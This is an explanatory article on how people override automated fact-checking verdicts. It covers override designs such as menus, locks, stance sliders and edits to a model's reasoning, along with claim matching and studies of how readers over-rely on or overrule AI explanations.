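# Overriding automated fact-checking verdicts: what happens when the human and the model disagree

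## What an override is and where it enters automated fact-checking

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. A typical system takes a claim, searches for evidence and gives a verdict, such as true, false or not enough evidence. In some systems, a person who disagrees with the model's verdict can replace it with their own, which is called an override. The term also covers a change to a step that leads to the verdict, such as the model's reading of a single source.

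### From a claim to a verdict

In *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking*, Das, Liu and colleagues (2023) divide fact-checking into four stages: detecting claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting veracity (deciding what the evidence shows) and explaining the result. Overrides mostly concern the evidence and the veracity prediction.

Take the claim that a five-year-old boy received an invoice for missing a birthday party. It is true, oddly enough. Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues used it in 2018 as one of the test claims in *Believe it or not*, a study of a fact-checking tool that users can correct. The tool handles a claim like this:

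1. It searches for relevant articles.
2. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) compares the claim with each article's headline and estimates the article's stance: support, neutral or deny.
3. Each source gets a reputation, which is higher if the source supported true claims and denied false ones in the training data.
4. A second classifier combines stances and reputations into a verdict with a confidence, say 80% that the claim is true.

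Confidence means the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. Many models report a percentage without being calibrated, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether a model is calibrated.

The stance classifier takes only the headline as input. Suppose a newspaper runs the invoice story under the headline "Would you bill a child for skipping a party?" The article confirms the claim, but the classifier may well label the headline neutral. Anyone who opens the article can see that it supports the claim, which makes this about the simplest case for an override.

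Newer systems leave most of the judging to a large language model, which creates new places for a verdict to go wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines one such pipeline. The model receives the claim and up to eight passages, and returns a verdict, plus a stance and a confidence for each passage. Fixed rules then check the reply. For instance, they keep a verdict of "supported" only if the model marked at least one passage as supporting with a confidence of 0.6 or more. One test claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that refutes this, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field contained "supported". The rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information",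 which was also wrong.

Similar cases appeared in a test where the evidence was easy to find. The pipeline's simplest search set-up labelled 34 claims "not enough information" even though they had a definite answer. The model already had all the evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and the rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. The model was small (9 billion parameters), so the numbers may not hold for stronger models. A rule that changes a verdict is not an override, because no person takes part, but it does mean that someone who sees "not enough information" cannot tell from the label whether the search failed, the model misjudged the evidence or a rule changed the verdict.

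### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene at almost any point in this chain. At the evidence stage, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Scrutinizer, that checks claims against databases. Scrutinizer proposes fragments of a database query, and experts approve or correct them before the system uses the query to judge the claim.

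The stances and reputations come one step later, and both appear as sliders in Nguyen and colleagues' tool. A user who has read the invoice article can drag its stance from neutral to support, or lower the reputation of a site they consider unreliable, and the overall verdict updates at once.

With language models, an override can also enter through the written reasoning. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert read the model's reasoning and either accept the proposed verdict or object in ordinary language. The software turns each objection into an edit that may remove a step, rewrite it or add guidance. The model then derives the verdict again from the edited text.

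Finally, a person can set the verdict. In the browser extension that Nguyen-Truong and colleagues built for checking statistical claims in articles, the AI suggests a verdict, but the reader always chooses which one to submit. An override there is a submitted verdict that differs from the AI's suggestion.

Correcting a step does not always change the verdict. Someone who corrects the stance assigned to one article still leaves the verdict to the model, and it will not change if four other articles outweigh the corrected one. Many tools let users correct steps but not set the verdict. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues compared 18 systems, including their own, for checking claims against data or for closely related tasks. Eight fully support overriding the AI, four fully support a verdict by the user, and three do both.

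### Complaints, appeals and handoffs

Several other things look like overrides and are not.

A complaint that something is wrong doesn't change a verdict until somebody with the authority to act on it does so. One good reason for this is that complaints may be politically motivated. Several of the 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) thought that users flag social media posts more out of political allegiance than concern for accuracy.

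An appeal comes from the person whose content received the rating. Instagram accepts requests for review on two grounds: the owner has corrected the content, or believes that the rating is inaccurate. The Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake has similar rules in StopFake's *Policy for Corrections* (2024), and asks anyone who disputes a finding for convincing evidence. Either way the fact-checkers decide, not the author. It would also be a mistake to treat every successful appeal as proof of a bad rating, since StopFake usually hears from people after they have fixed the post. In those cases the rating was right and the content changed. (Deleting the post is no shortcut: according to Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts*, it leaves the strike against the page in place and prevents the fact-checker from processing a correction.)

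In a handoff, the system passes a case to a person before giving any verdict. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* explains that the company's software predicts which posts are likely to be misinformation and sends them to outside fact-checkers. A fact-checker who then finds a post accurate rejects the software's prediction but does not replace a verdict, because the software gave none. The arrangement no longer covers every country. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, said the company would end the programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, where volunteers write and rate the corrections.

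### Who does the overriding

The same click carries very different authority depending on who makes it.

Professional fact-checkers publish verdicts under their organisation's name and answer for them. Signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network's code must disclose their correction policies and document each check well enough for others to replicate it. When professionals overrule a model, their verdict can become the public one.

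Paid raters judge claims for a fee, usually for researchers or a company that needs labelled data, and don't decide how their answers are used. Much of the experimental evidence comes from these raters, but their tasks often don't include a full override. For example, in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers a model's verdicts and offered them two buttons, "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". Pressing the second button declines the model's verdict without replacing it.

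Ordinary readers have authority over little beyond their own beliefs. A reader who lowers a newspaper's reputation with a slider gets a verdict that better fits their own view of newspapers. That verdict may be better or worse, but it binds nobody else. Community Notes volunteers come closer to public authority, but only collectively, because a note appears when contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful.

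### What professionals want from an automated verdict

Professional fact-checkers, who have the most authority, are also rather sceptical of automated verdicts. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024, for about an hour each over Zoom. They described a claim they had recently checked, the tools they used and what an automated system would have to tell them. New themes stopped appearing after eight interviews. But the sample was small, and everyone was interviewed in English and described their own habits, so the study is better evidence of what professionals say they want than of what they do when a model contradicts them.

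Above all, they wanted to be able to check the machine's work. Nine of the ten raised verifiability, meaning that an explanation should point to the passage, video frame or timestamp behind the verdict so that a person can check it. Nine also raised replicability, the ability of a reader to retrace the whole check, including the sources consulted and the search terms. They wanted to know what information was missing, because a fact-checker can then phone someone who has it. Seven wanted to know about the system's origins, especially its training data. For some this was a practical concern. A Nigerian journalist, for example, had found that most AI tools did not understand his accent.

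The fact-checkers' doubts followed from the same standard. They worried about bias, invented facts, and claims that are neither simply true nor simply false. They insisted on primary sources such as court documents and official statistics, whereas automated systems tend to rely on news articles and Wikipedia. Several found the tools unreliable because nobody could see how they reached a result. A fact-checker who can't see this can't really correct the model, and can only redo the whole check and see whether the answers match.

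Confidence scores did not help much. One Polish interviewee asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare figure of 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would love to see the same figure with a reason, such as a key report coming from a scientist with a history of retractions. But an Indian fact-checker who was about half sure that a piece of media was AI-generated said that a tool's high score, even unexplained, made him more confident.

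The labels were a further difficulty. Some organisations publish verdicts of a sentence or more because "half-true" does not specify which half is true, and an override menu with three options cannot record such a verdict. AVeriTeC, a research dataset of real claims from fact-checking organisations, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence. However, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), no system in the second competition on the dataset scored above 0.1 on that label or on "not enough evidence". A professional is also likely to have something to add when a claim falls under either of these labels.

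The scepticism has not clearly faded so far as models have improved. Many of the fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed said that AI should assist and should not publish notes without human oversight. Of the 141 organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 53.3% had built AI tools into their work, most commonly for research. Yet the share expecting AI to take the lead within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%, while 73% expected it to play a supporting role. Accuracy is probably not the main obstacle, since an organisation that has to show how it reached a verdict can do little with one it cannot explain, even if the verdict is correct.

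### Four outcomes

A model's verdict is either right or wrong, and the person reviewing it either accepts or overrules it. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might turn out for 1,000 claims.

| | Person accepts | Person overrules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

On its own, the model is right 90% of the time. If we assume for now that the only labels are true and false, overruling a wrong verdict always produces the right one. The final verdicts are then right in 855 + 60 = 915 cases, or 91.5%. The person followed the model in 40 cases where it was wrong, which is called over-reliance, and departed from it in 45 cases where it was right, which is called under-reliance.

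Override precision is the share of overrides in which the person was right, here 60 out of 105, or 57%. With two labels, overrides raise accuracy exactly when this figure is above 50%, because each correct override adds one correct verdict and each wrong one removes one. With more labels the threshold can be lower, since a person can also replace one wrong verdict with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. If 10 of the 60 correct overrides had done this instead, override precision would drop to 48%, but accuracy would still rise slightly, to 90.5%.

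The reviewer caught 60% of the model's errors but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, because the model had nine times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, and overruling just 5% of the right ones introduced 45 new errors. If the same reviewer overruled right and wrong verdicts at the same rates with a model that is right 98% of the time, the overrides would lower accuracy to 94.3%. A sensible reviewer would presumably overrule a better model less often, but only if they knew it was better.

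A log of the tool's use contains only the bottom row of the table, 895 acceptances and 105 overrides. Splitting those totals into right and wrong requires a reference label, the answer used to score both human and model, which may itself be wrong. For the 105 disagreements, this label can come from adjudication, a further review that compares the evidence on each side. The acceptances are harder to interpret because they are silent acceptances, verdicts left unchanged whether or not anyone checked them. A reviewer who read every source leaves the same record as one who read none. Finding out what the reviewer would have concluded alone requires a blind label, a verdict given before or without seeing the model's.

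## What the system does with a human correction

In the table of four outcomes, an override only replaced one verdict with another. Some real systems work this way, storing the person's verdict without changing anything that led to the model's. Others take a corrected input, or a comment on the model's reasoning, and compute a new verdict, which may not be the one the person had in mind.

### Replacing the verdict

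The simplest design puts a menu next to the verdict. The person picks another label, and the software saves it without recalculating anything. The big advantage is that people get exactly the verdict they chose.

The drawback is that the rest of the page stays as it was. Suppose the model labelled a claim true because it classified four articles as supporting it, and a fact-checker changes the label to false. The page now shows "false" above four articles marked "support". A colleague who opens it later can't tell whether the fact-checker found a fifth article, thought the model had misclassified the four, or selected the wrong label by mistake.

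The correction may also not last. Software may repeat a check when new articles appear or when the developers install a new model. If whatever misled the model the first time is still there, the new check can repeat the mistake and overwrite the correction. Fixed rules can overwrite it too. For example, a developer could add an override menu to the pipeline that Pavlíček and colleagues studied but still run the pipeline's rules last. If a fact-checker then chose "supported" because of a phone call to a primary source, the rules would remove that verdict because the model had marked no passage as supporting.

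### Locks and out-of-date verdicts

One remedy is to lock the human verdict. Dejan's Fact & Gap Checker, a developer's tool, is a simple example. Its automated checks label each claim correct, incorrect or a gap. A person can rule that a claim is correct or incorrect, and later automated checks do not change that verdict. If somebody withdraws the ruling, the claim goes back to automated evaluation.

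Meedan Check, an open-source tool for fact-checking teams, also has a lock, but it prevents changes by colleagues rather than by a model. According to Code for Africa's training course *How to use Check for fact-checking*, journalists, editors and owners can all change an item's status. Owners and editors can also lock it, for instance to close an investigation. The menu next to the status then disappears, and Check adds a note to the item's log.

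Either kind of lock can preserve an outdated verdict, because it blocks every automated change, whether the model is repeating its old mistake or has found evidence that did not exist when the person ruled. One test claim in Nguyen and colleagues' study was that there is a case of Ebola in Kansas City, which was false when journalists checked it. Suppose a fact-checker locks that verdict and a hospital confirms a case the following month. An unlocked system would probably find the new reports and might well change its verdict, but the locked one would keep showing "false", with a person's authority behind it, until someone reviewed it.

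The obvious fix is to give each human verdict an expiry date. When a verdict expires, it is safer to send the claim back to a person, because automated evaluation may repeat the model's original error. Expiry suits claims that can change in a day, such as whether a city has a case of Ebola, much better than claims about settled events, such as whether the boy received the invoice for the birthday party. Asking someone to confirm the invoice every six months would waste their time.

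Another option is to let the model keep checking in the background without changing the verdict, and to alert a person when it finds a source published after the ruling or a change to a source that the ruling relied on. Disagreement alone can't trigger the alert, because the model already disagreed when the person overrode it. The alert will still miss new evidence that the search doesn't find.

Putting the date in the claim also helps. "There was no case of Ebola in Kansas City on 1 October" does not go out of date, although a reader in November may still assume it is current.

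### Correcting the inputs

Nguyen and colleagues built their 2018 tool around corrections to the inputs, which users make with the sliders for stance and reputation. When a user moves a slider, the software repeats only the last step, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Because this formula is simple and the software doesn't run a new search or retrain either classifier, the verdict can change while the user is still looking at the slider.

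A simplified version with invented numbers shows what a slider can and can't do. It counts support as +1, neutral as 0 and denial as −1, and multiplies each stance by a weight for the source's reputation. The results add up to a score *s*, and the probability that the claim is true is 1 / (1 + e^−*s*).

Suppose there are four articles. The first comes from a source with a weight of 1, and the others from sources with a weight of 0.5. The model reads the first three as supporting the claim and the last as denying it, so *s* is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the claim comes out as 82% likely to be true. A user can now do several things:

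- Correct the first article from support to deny. The score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the verdict changes to false.
- Correct the second article instead. The score falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The verdict is still true, only with less confidence.
- Halve the reputation of the first source. The score falls to 1 and the probability to 73%.

If the verdict doesn't change after a correction, it may still be right, since the other articles may be good evidence. But if the model has misread most of the articles, the user has to open and correct them one by one, which takes much longer than choosing "false" from a menu would.

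The tool gives users some help in judging sources. Each source has a page listing its articles in the training data, the stance journalists assigned to each, and whether the claim turned out to be true. A user who finds a newspaper's reputation suspiciously low can see which stories produced it. The training data were fairly small, though, with 300 claims and 2,595 articles.

### Did the sliders help?

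Nguyen and colleagues tested the tool with crowdworkers, who judged five claims that the models had not seen in training. Three were false: that Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for a failed drug test, that Kansas City had a case of Ebola, and that the police officer leading the Charlie Hebdo investigation had killed himself. The two true claims were the birthday invoice and a report that an Indian government employee had lost his job after staying away from work for 24 years.

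Both classifiers were about 70% accurate on average, but accuracy varied widely by claim. The stance classifier misread 80% of the articles about Woods and 90% of those about Ebola, but none of the articles about the two true claims. The errors about Woods probably occurred because the training data contained many articles supporting a different claim about him, and the classifier had learned to treat his name as a sign of support.

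The first experiment had 113 participants and no working sliders. One group saw only headlines and sources, while the other also saw the model's stances and reputations. Each wrong stance shown made people's judgements less accurate (p = 0.014, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone). Correct stances seemed to help, but the effect was smaller and the evidence weaker (p = 0.064). Everyone then saw the model's overall verdict and could revise their answer, which tended to help when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong.

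The second experiment, with 109 participants, tested the sliders. Fifty-eight people could move them, and 51 saw the same page with everything fixed. Participants labelled each claim true or false and stated their confidence, then won or lost up to 20 points based on both. The slider group earned 1.72 more points per claim, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). The standard error was 1.23, giving a 95% interval of about −0.7 to 4.1 points, which is compatible with either a modest benefit or a slight loss.

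The sliders seemed to help most on the three false claims, where the model was weakest and the slider group scored higher on average. On the two true claims, where the model was already right, the typical score was about the same in both groups. But the lower-scoring people in the slider group did worse than their counterparts without sliders, apparently because some of them abandoned a correct answer.

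It is less clear that moving the sliders helped. Of the people who had them, 79% used them on the first claim, 59% on the second and about 45% on the rest, and those who used them scored no better than those who didn't. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people learned to doubt the model on the first claim, where it badly misread the articles, and still doubted it on the second. This is plausible, but there were only five claims and the difference was not significant, so it may be due to chance.

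Correcting the inputs can't help when the problem lies in how the model combines them, or in a reference label that reasonable people might dispute. For example, none of the articles about the Charlie Hebdo claim denied it, but the journalists who supplied the reference label had rated it false because the reports exaggerated what had happened. A user who read every article and set every stance correctly would have pushed the verdict towards "true" and lost points for it. One participant, apparently talking about this claim, complained that they had been completely sure it was true and had even followed the links to verify the sources.

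Sliders also make it easy for users to get the verdict they want. A user who wants a claim to be false can lower the reputation of each source that supports it until the software rates the claim false, and the result looks like independent confirmation. Nguyen and colleagues warned that people could build their own echo chambers this way, and that rival groups might try to manipulate the tool if users could share their corrections.

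These results come from two simple classifiers in 2018 and are little evidence of how accurate automated fact-checking is today. The findings about people are probably more durable, although the sample of claims was tiny.

### What people look at when they can intervene

A later laboratory study, *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior* (Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), used an eye-tracker to record where 40 participants looked as they judged 24 claims about COVID-19, such as whether people without symptoms can transmit it. Each participant checked 12 claims with working sliders and 12 with fixed values. The fact-checking system was a mock-up for which the researchers had picked the claims and five articles for each, and had labelled the stances themselves.

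With working sliders, people looked at the page more often and for longer in total, and both effects were large. They also spent more time reading the underlying articles. This effect was smaller but arguably more interesting, because reading the article is how someone would discover that the model had misread it. People paid the most attention to headlines and rather little to the model's overall verdict. Participants did not report a significantly higher mental workload when the sliders worked.

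These findings don't show that the sliders led to better judgements. Participants rated each claim before and after using the system, but Shi and colleagues did not analyse those ratings. They also acknowledge that some of the extra looking may come simply from operating the sliders. Participants had no time limit and no reward for accuracy, and someone with many claims to check and little time may read less patiently.

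### Editing the reasoning

Correcting a language model often means correcting a step in its argument. In an example from Sahnan and colleagues, a model labeled a claim about a gun ban as true because it relied on an inauthentic source and treated a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns. A stance slider could not correct this confusion between two policies.

Co-FactChecker turns an expert's objections into edits to the first model's reasoning. A second, smaller model, the editor, makes these edits. It deletes or rewrites steps in place, then condenses any general guidance and adds it at the end. For rewrites and guidance, it drafts several versions and another model picks the best. The software then removes the old verdict, and the first model continues from the edited text until it reaches a new one.

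The expert can then comment again. A comment can change how the model uses the documents it already has, but the system does not search for new evidence between rounds.

The more familiar way to correct a language model is to reply to it in a chat. The weakness of this is that the expert's correction is added below the mistake without removing it, so the model reads both when it writes its next answer. Sahnan and colleagues turn this into a formal argument. Let L* be the lowest expected loss (roughly, the lowest error) possible once the mistaken step is gone. They assume that as long as the step stays in the text and influences the verdict at all, the loss is at least L* + β, where β is greater than zero. No comment, however detailed, can then bring the loss below L* + β, whereas an edit can reach L* by removing the step.

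The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If a model can read "ignore step four, the source is fake" and then actually ignore step four, β is zero and the advantage disappears. The proof also compares the best possible edit with the best possible chat, but in practice a small model chooses the edits and may choose badly. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a leftover mistake hurts the performance of real models.

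### How well editing worked

The automatic tests used 987 claims from four fact-checking sites, a set called ExClaim, and 172 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes that were neither fully true nor fully false. Another language model, with access to the published fact-check, wrote the comments in place of a human expert, for up to three rounds per claim. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system finds more of the claims that belong under each label and wrongly puts fewer others there.

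| | ExClaim | Ambiguous Snopes claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Comments in a chat | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Chat, with the model told to edit its own reasoning | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Co-FactChecker, guidance only | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Co-FactChecker, all edits | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Comments clearly helped, and Co-FactChecker did better than the model alone on both sets. Its lead over an ordinary chat is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero on both ExClaim (−0.04 to 0.12) and the Snopes claims (−0.001 to 0.14).

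The guidance-only row doesn't fit the theory well. The editor deletes and rewrites nothing in that version, so the mistaken steps stay in the text, yet F1 falls by only 0.02 and 0.01. Perhaps the comment's position matters most, inside unfinished reasoning rather than below a finished answer. Deleting the mistakes did more for the reasoning itself, which matched the published fact-checks noticeably better with all edits than with guidance alone. That may matter more to a professional who has to show how they reached a verdict.

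The lead over chat also tended to shrink with larger models. On the Snopes claims it was 0.08 with a 14-billion-parameter model, 0.04 with a 32-billion one and 0.02 with a 70-billion one. Stronger models may be better at disregarding a step after a user says it is wrong. If so, the case for editing will depend increasingly on the quality of the written record, where Co-FactChecker kept a clear lead with the 70-billion model.

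These scores are all low, even though the stand-in expert was given the published answer. This is partly because the sites use finely graded labels, such as "mostly true" and "mixture". But if the test had let the stand-in replace the label itself, F1 would have been 1 by construction, so much of what the expert knows is lost between the comment and the verdict. A real expert, who wouldn't have the published answer, would presumably lose more.

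In a small second study, two professional fact-checkers and three researchers used both Co-FactChecker and a chat to work on claims drawn from a pool of 14, with three rounds of comments in each system. Overall they preferred Co-FactChecker to the chat, in which the model sometimes lost track of the claim altogether. But when asked whether this kind of collaboration would speed up the work, their average rating was 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential."

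Participants complained that in one case the editor misinterpreted a comment and made the wrong edits, which led the reasoning off track and made it hard to correct. An expert who picks the wrong label from a menu can pick again, but an expert whose comment is misinterpreted has to work out what the software did to the argument. Participants also found that the model treated the retrieved evidence as complete when it wasn't, and then speculated about what was missing. Editing the reasoning would not fix the verdict on the Labor Day claim described earlier, because the written reasoning was already correct and the verdict field contradicted it.

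### How far a correction reaches

A correction can apply to one user, to one claim for everybody, or to every claim that resembles it. When a reader moves a slider to personalize a verdict, a mistake misleads only that reader. When a fact-checker changes the status of an item in a shared tool, colleagues see the new status too. The largest effects come from claim matching, which *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi and Gaffney, 2021) defines as finding pairs of messages that a single fact-check can serve.

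Fact-checkers want this because many people send the same rumour to an organisation's tipline, a number to which the public can forward suspicious messages. Meedan, the non-profit behind Check, has said that the tool at first recognised only identical submissions, so staff had to mark similar ones by hand. Later versions could suggest similar items. With image matching, Meedan reported, similar images and memes could automatically receive the original's tags, notes and verdict, and journalists could group hundreds of them together. On WhatsApp, when a message closely matches one already checked, Meedan's software can immediately reply with the existing fact-check.

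When a system applies a verdict to matching claims, one wrong verdict can become hundreds, and a right verdict can become wrong when applied to another claim. Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* gives the example of two claims about inflation, that it is "about 3%" and that it is "exactly 2.9%". If a fact-checker confirms the exact figure, the vague claim is also true. But if inflation is 3.1%, the vague claim is true and the exact one is false, so the system can't safely apply the verdict on one to the other. Even identical sentences may need different verdicts, because they may refer to different years or countries in different articles.

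Meta's system is the clearest deployed example of software applying one human verdict to other posts, although its fact-checkers don't override a model's verdict. After a fact-checker rates a post, software finds identical and nearly identical posts and adds the fact-check notice to them too. Meta generally doesn't extend the notice to posts that make a similar claim in other words, on the grounds that a small difference in phrasing can change whether a claim is true. As a result, many reworded versions of a false claim go unlabeled, but fewer accurate posts are labeled by mistake.

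The caution makes sense because Facebook and Instagram show posts rated false or altered to far fewer people, and may do the same to near-identical copies. Accounts that repeatedly share such posts can also lose the ability to earn money from advertising. Matching complicates appeals too, because what should happen to the copies depends on why an appeal succeeds. If the rating was wrong, the notice should come off every copy, but if the author only corrected one post, the copies are still false. To handle both cases correctly, a tool has to record which verdicts came from which original and why the original changed. Even then, a WhatsApp user who received the old answer may keep believing it unless the tool sends a new one.

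Meta's fact-checking programme has ended in the United States. Elsewhere it was still running in January 2026, when the news site Indicator reported that Meta had renewed many contracts with fact-checkers to the end of the year, often for significantly less money. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing the programme there, but gave no date for the replacement. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's oversight board objected, pointing out that the notes often rely on fact-checks.

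The American experience suggests that volunteers don't simply take over the work of professional fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The comparable figure for X was 20.5%. Meta replied that its programme is still young and that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did. Meta's claim is compatible with the 3% figure if volunteers are mostly writing about other posts.

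## When people overrule the model and when they give way

A system can only use a correction if someone disagrees with the model and acts on that disagreement. What the screen shows strongly affects whether people do.

Even a verdict without an explanation sways people. In *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (2023), people judged news articles with advice from an algorithm that was only 70% accurate. They agreed with it 72.5% of the time overall, and more than half the time when it was wrong. The advice still helped them on average. Even people who never check a model's verdicts will usually be right if the model usually is.

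Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten health statements from −10 (sure it is incorrect) to 10 (sure it is correct). Participants then saw what they took to be an AI's verdict, wrong for half of the statements, and could change their rating. When the verdict came without an explanation, between 43% and 67% of people moved their rating towards it, depending on the statement. Some people also saw verdicts with a deliberately poor explanation, such as one that mentioned cats for a statement about humans. These verdicts influenced people about as much as those without an explanation, even though 42% of the people who saw them complained about the quality of the advice. The participants had little incentive to be accurate, so they may have given way more easily than someone who has to publish the result.

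### Convincing explanations for wrong verdicts

A good explanation pulls harder than a bare verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, showed this with 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims. The claims were hard on purpose, because other people had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and gave the right verdict 78% of the time. Five groups of 16 people saw different things:

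| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Verdict, explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time and took about a minute per claim, while people who read the passages were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed that anything was wrong.

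Participants' written accounts of how they decided give some idea of why people overrule a model. When those who saw only the explanation rightly rejected it, their most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave details that confirmed it. Better models presumably contradict themselves less often, which is good for accuracy but also takes away the clue that readers relied on most.

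When people wrongly rejected a correct explanation, they were mostly guessing or relying on personal knowledge. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

Si and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither clearly succeeded. When the passages were added to the explanation, people took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. For a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated that he ranks third and its refuting argument put him fifth, so a reader with only the two arguments can't tell which number ChatGPT made up.

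*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) later found a similar pattern when comparing aids for checking AI answers against documents. Both retrieved passages and explanations made people more efficient. But explanations also made people rely more on the AI and were associated with poorer detection of its errors, while people given passages tended, if anything, to trust it too little.

Explanations can also lead people to overrule a model. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and decided whether to overrule an AI's recommendation. They overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words relevant to the task, because they suspected gender bias. Their overrides were no more accurate as a result. The experiment did not involve fact-checking,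 but a political claim could easily raise similar suspicions.

### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is the most detailed test of these displays. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model had given to users. Three specially trained raters checked each sentence, and their majority verdict of accurate or inaccurate served as the reference label.

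The model tested was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes evidence word for word, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The software runs the model 50 times per sentence, discards outputs in the wrong format and takes the most common verdict among the remaining runs, which average about 33. Confidence is the share of those runs that agree with the verdict. If 20 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.61. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

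The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters recruited online, who could search the web but had no help from the model, were right on 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several raters was right on 80.6%. Replacing all of the model's verdicts with the raters' would have made the results much less accurate.

But the model made many of its mistakes on sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the model's for all others raised accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The gain is small, about 30 sentences, because people decided only 15% of the cases.

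The raters who produced this gain gave blind labels, and a fixed rule determined when to overrule the model. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates the result. Still, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone.

### Ten versions of the same page

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people judge its low-confidence sentences, even though it was less accurate than they were on these. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, judged sentences. One group saw none of the model's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. The table compares those nine groups with the first on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

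| What the screen showed | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
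| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Selected evidence shown with the search results was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). When the model was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the model was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

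People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts did even better when the model was right, at 86%. But their overall accuracy was only 69.8%, which implies they were right on roughly 45% of the sentences the model got wrong. Without any help they would have been right on about 61%. The page warned them in several places that the information might mislead them, and the instructions told them to be critical of it.

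The evidence did no harm, probably because a model can find the right sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as in the Labor Day claim described earlier. A list of quotations shows the person what the model found but not what it concluded, so their verdict is still a blind label, although the model has influenced what they read. The model's reasoning and verdict also reveal its conclusion, which was wrong for four in ten of these sentences.

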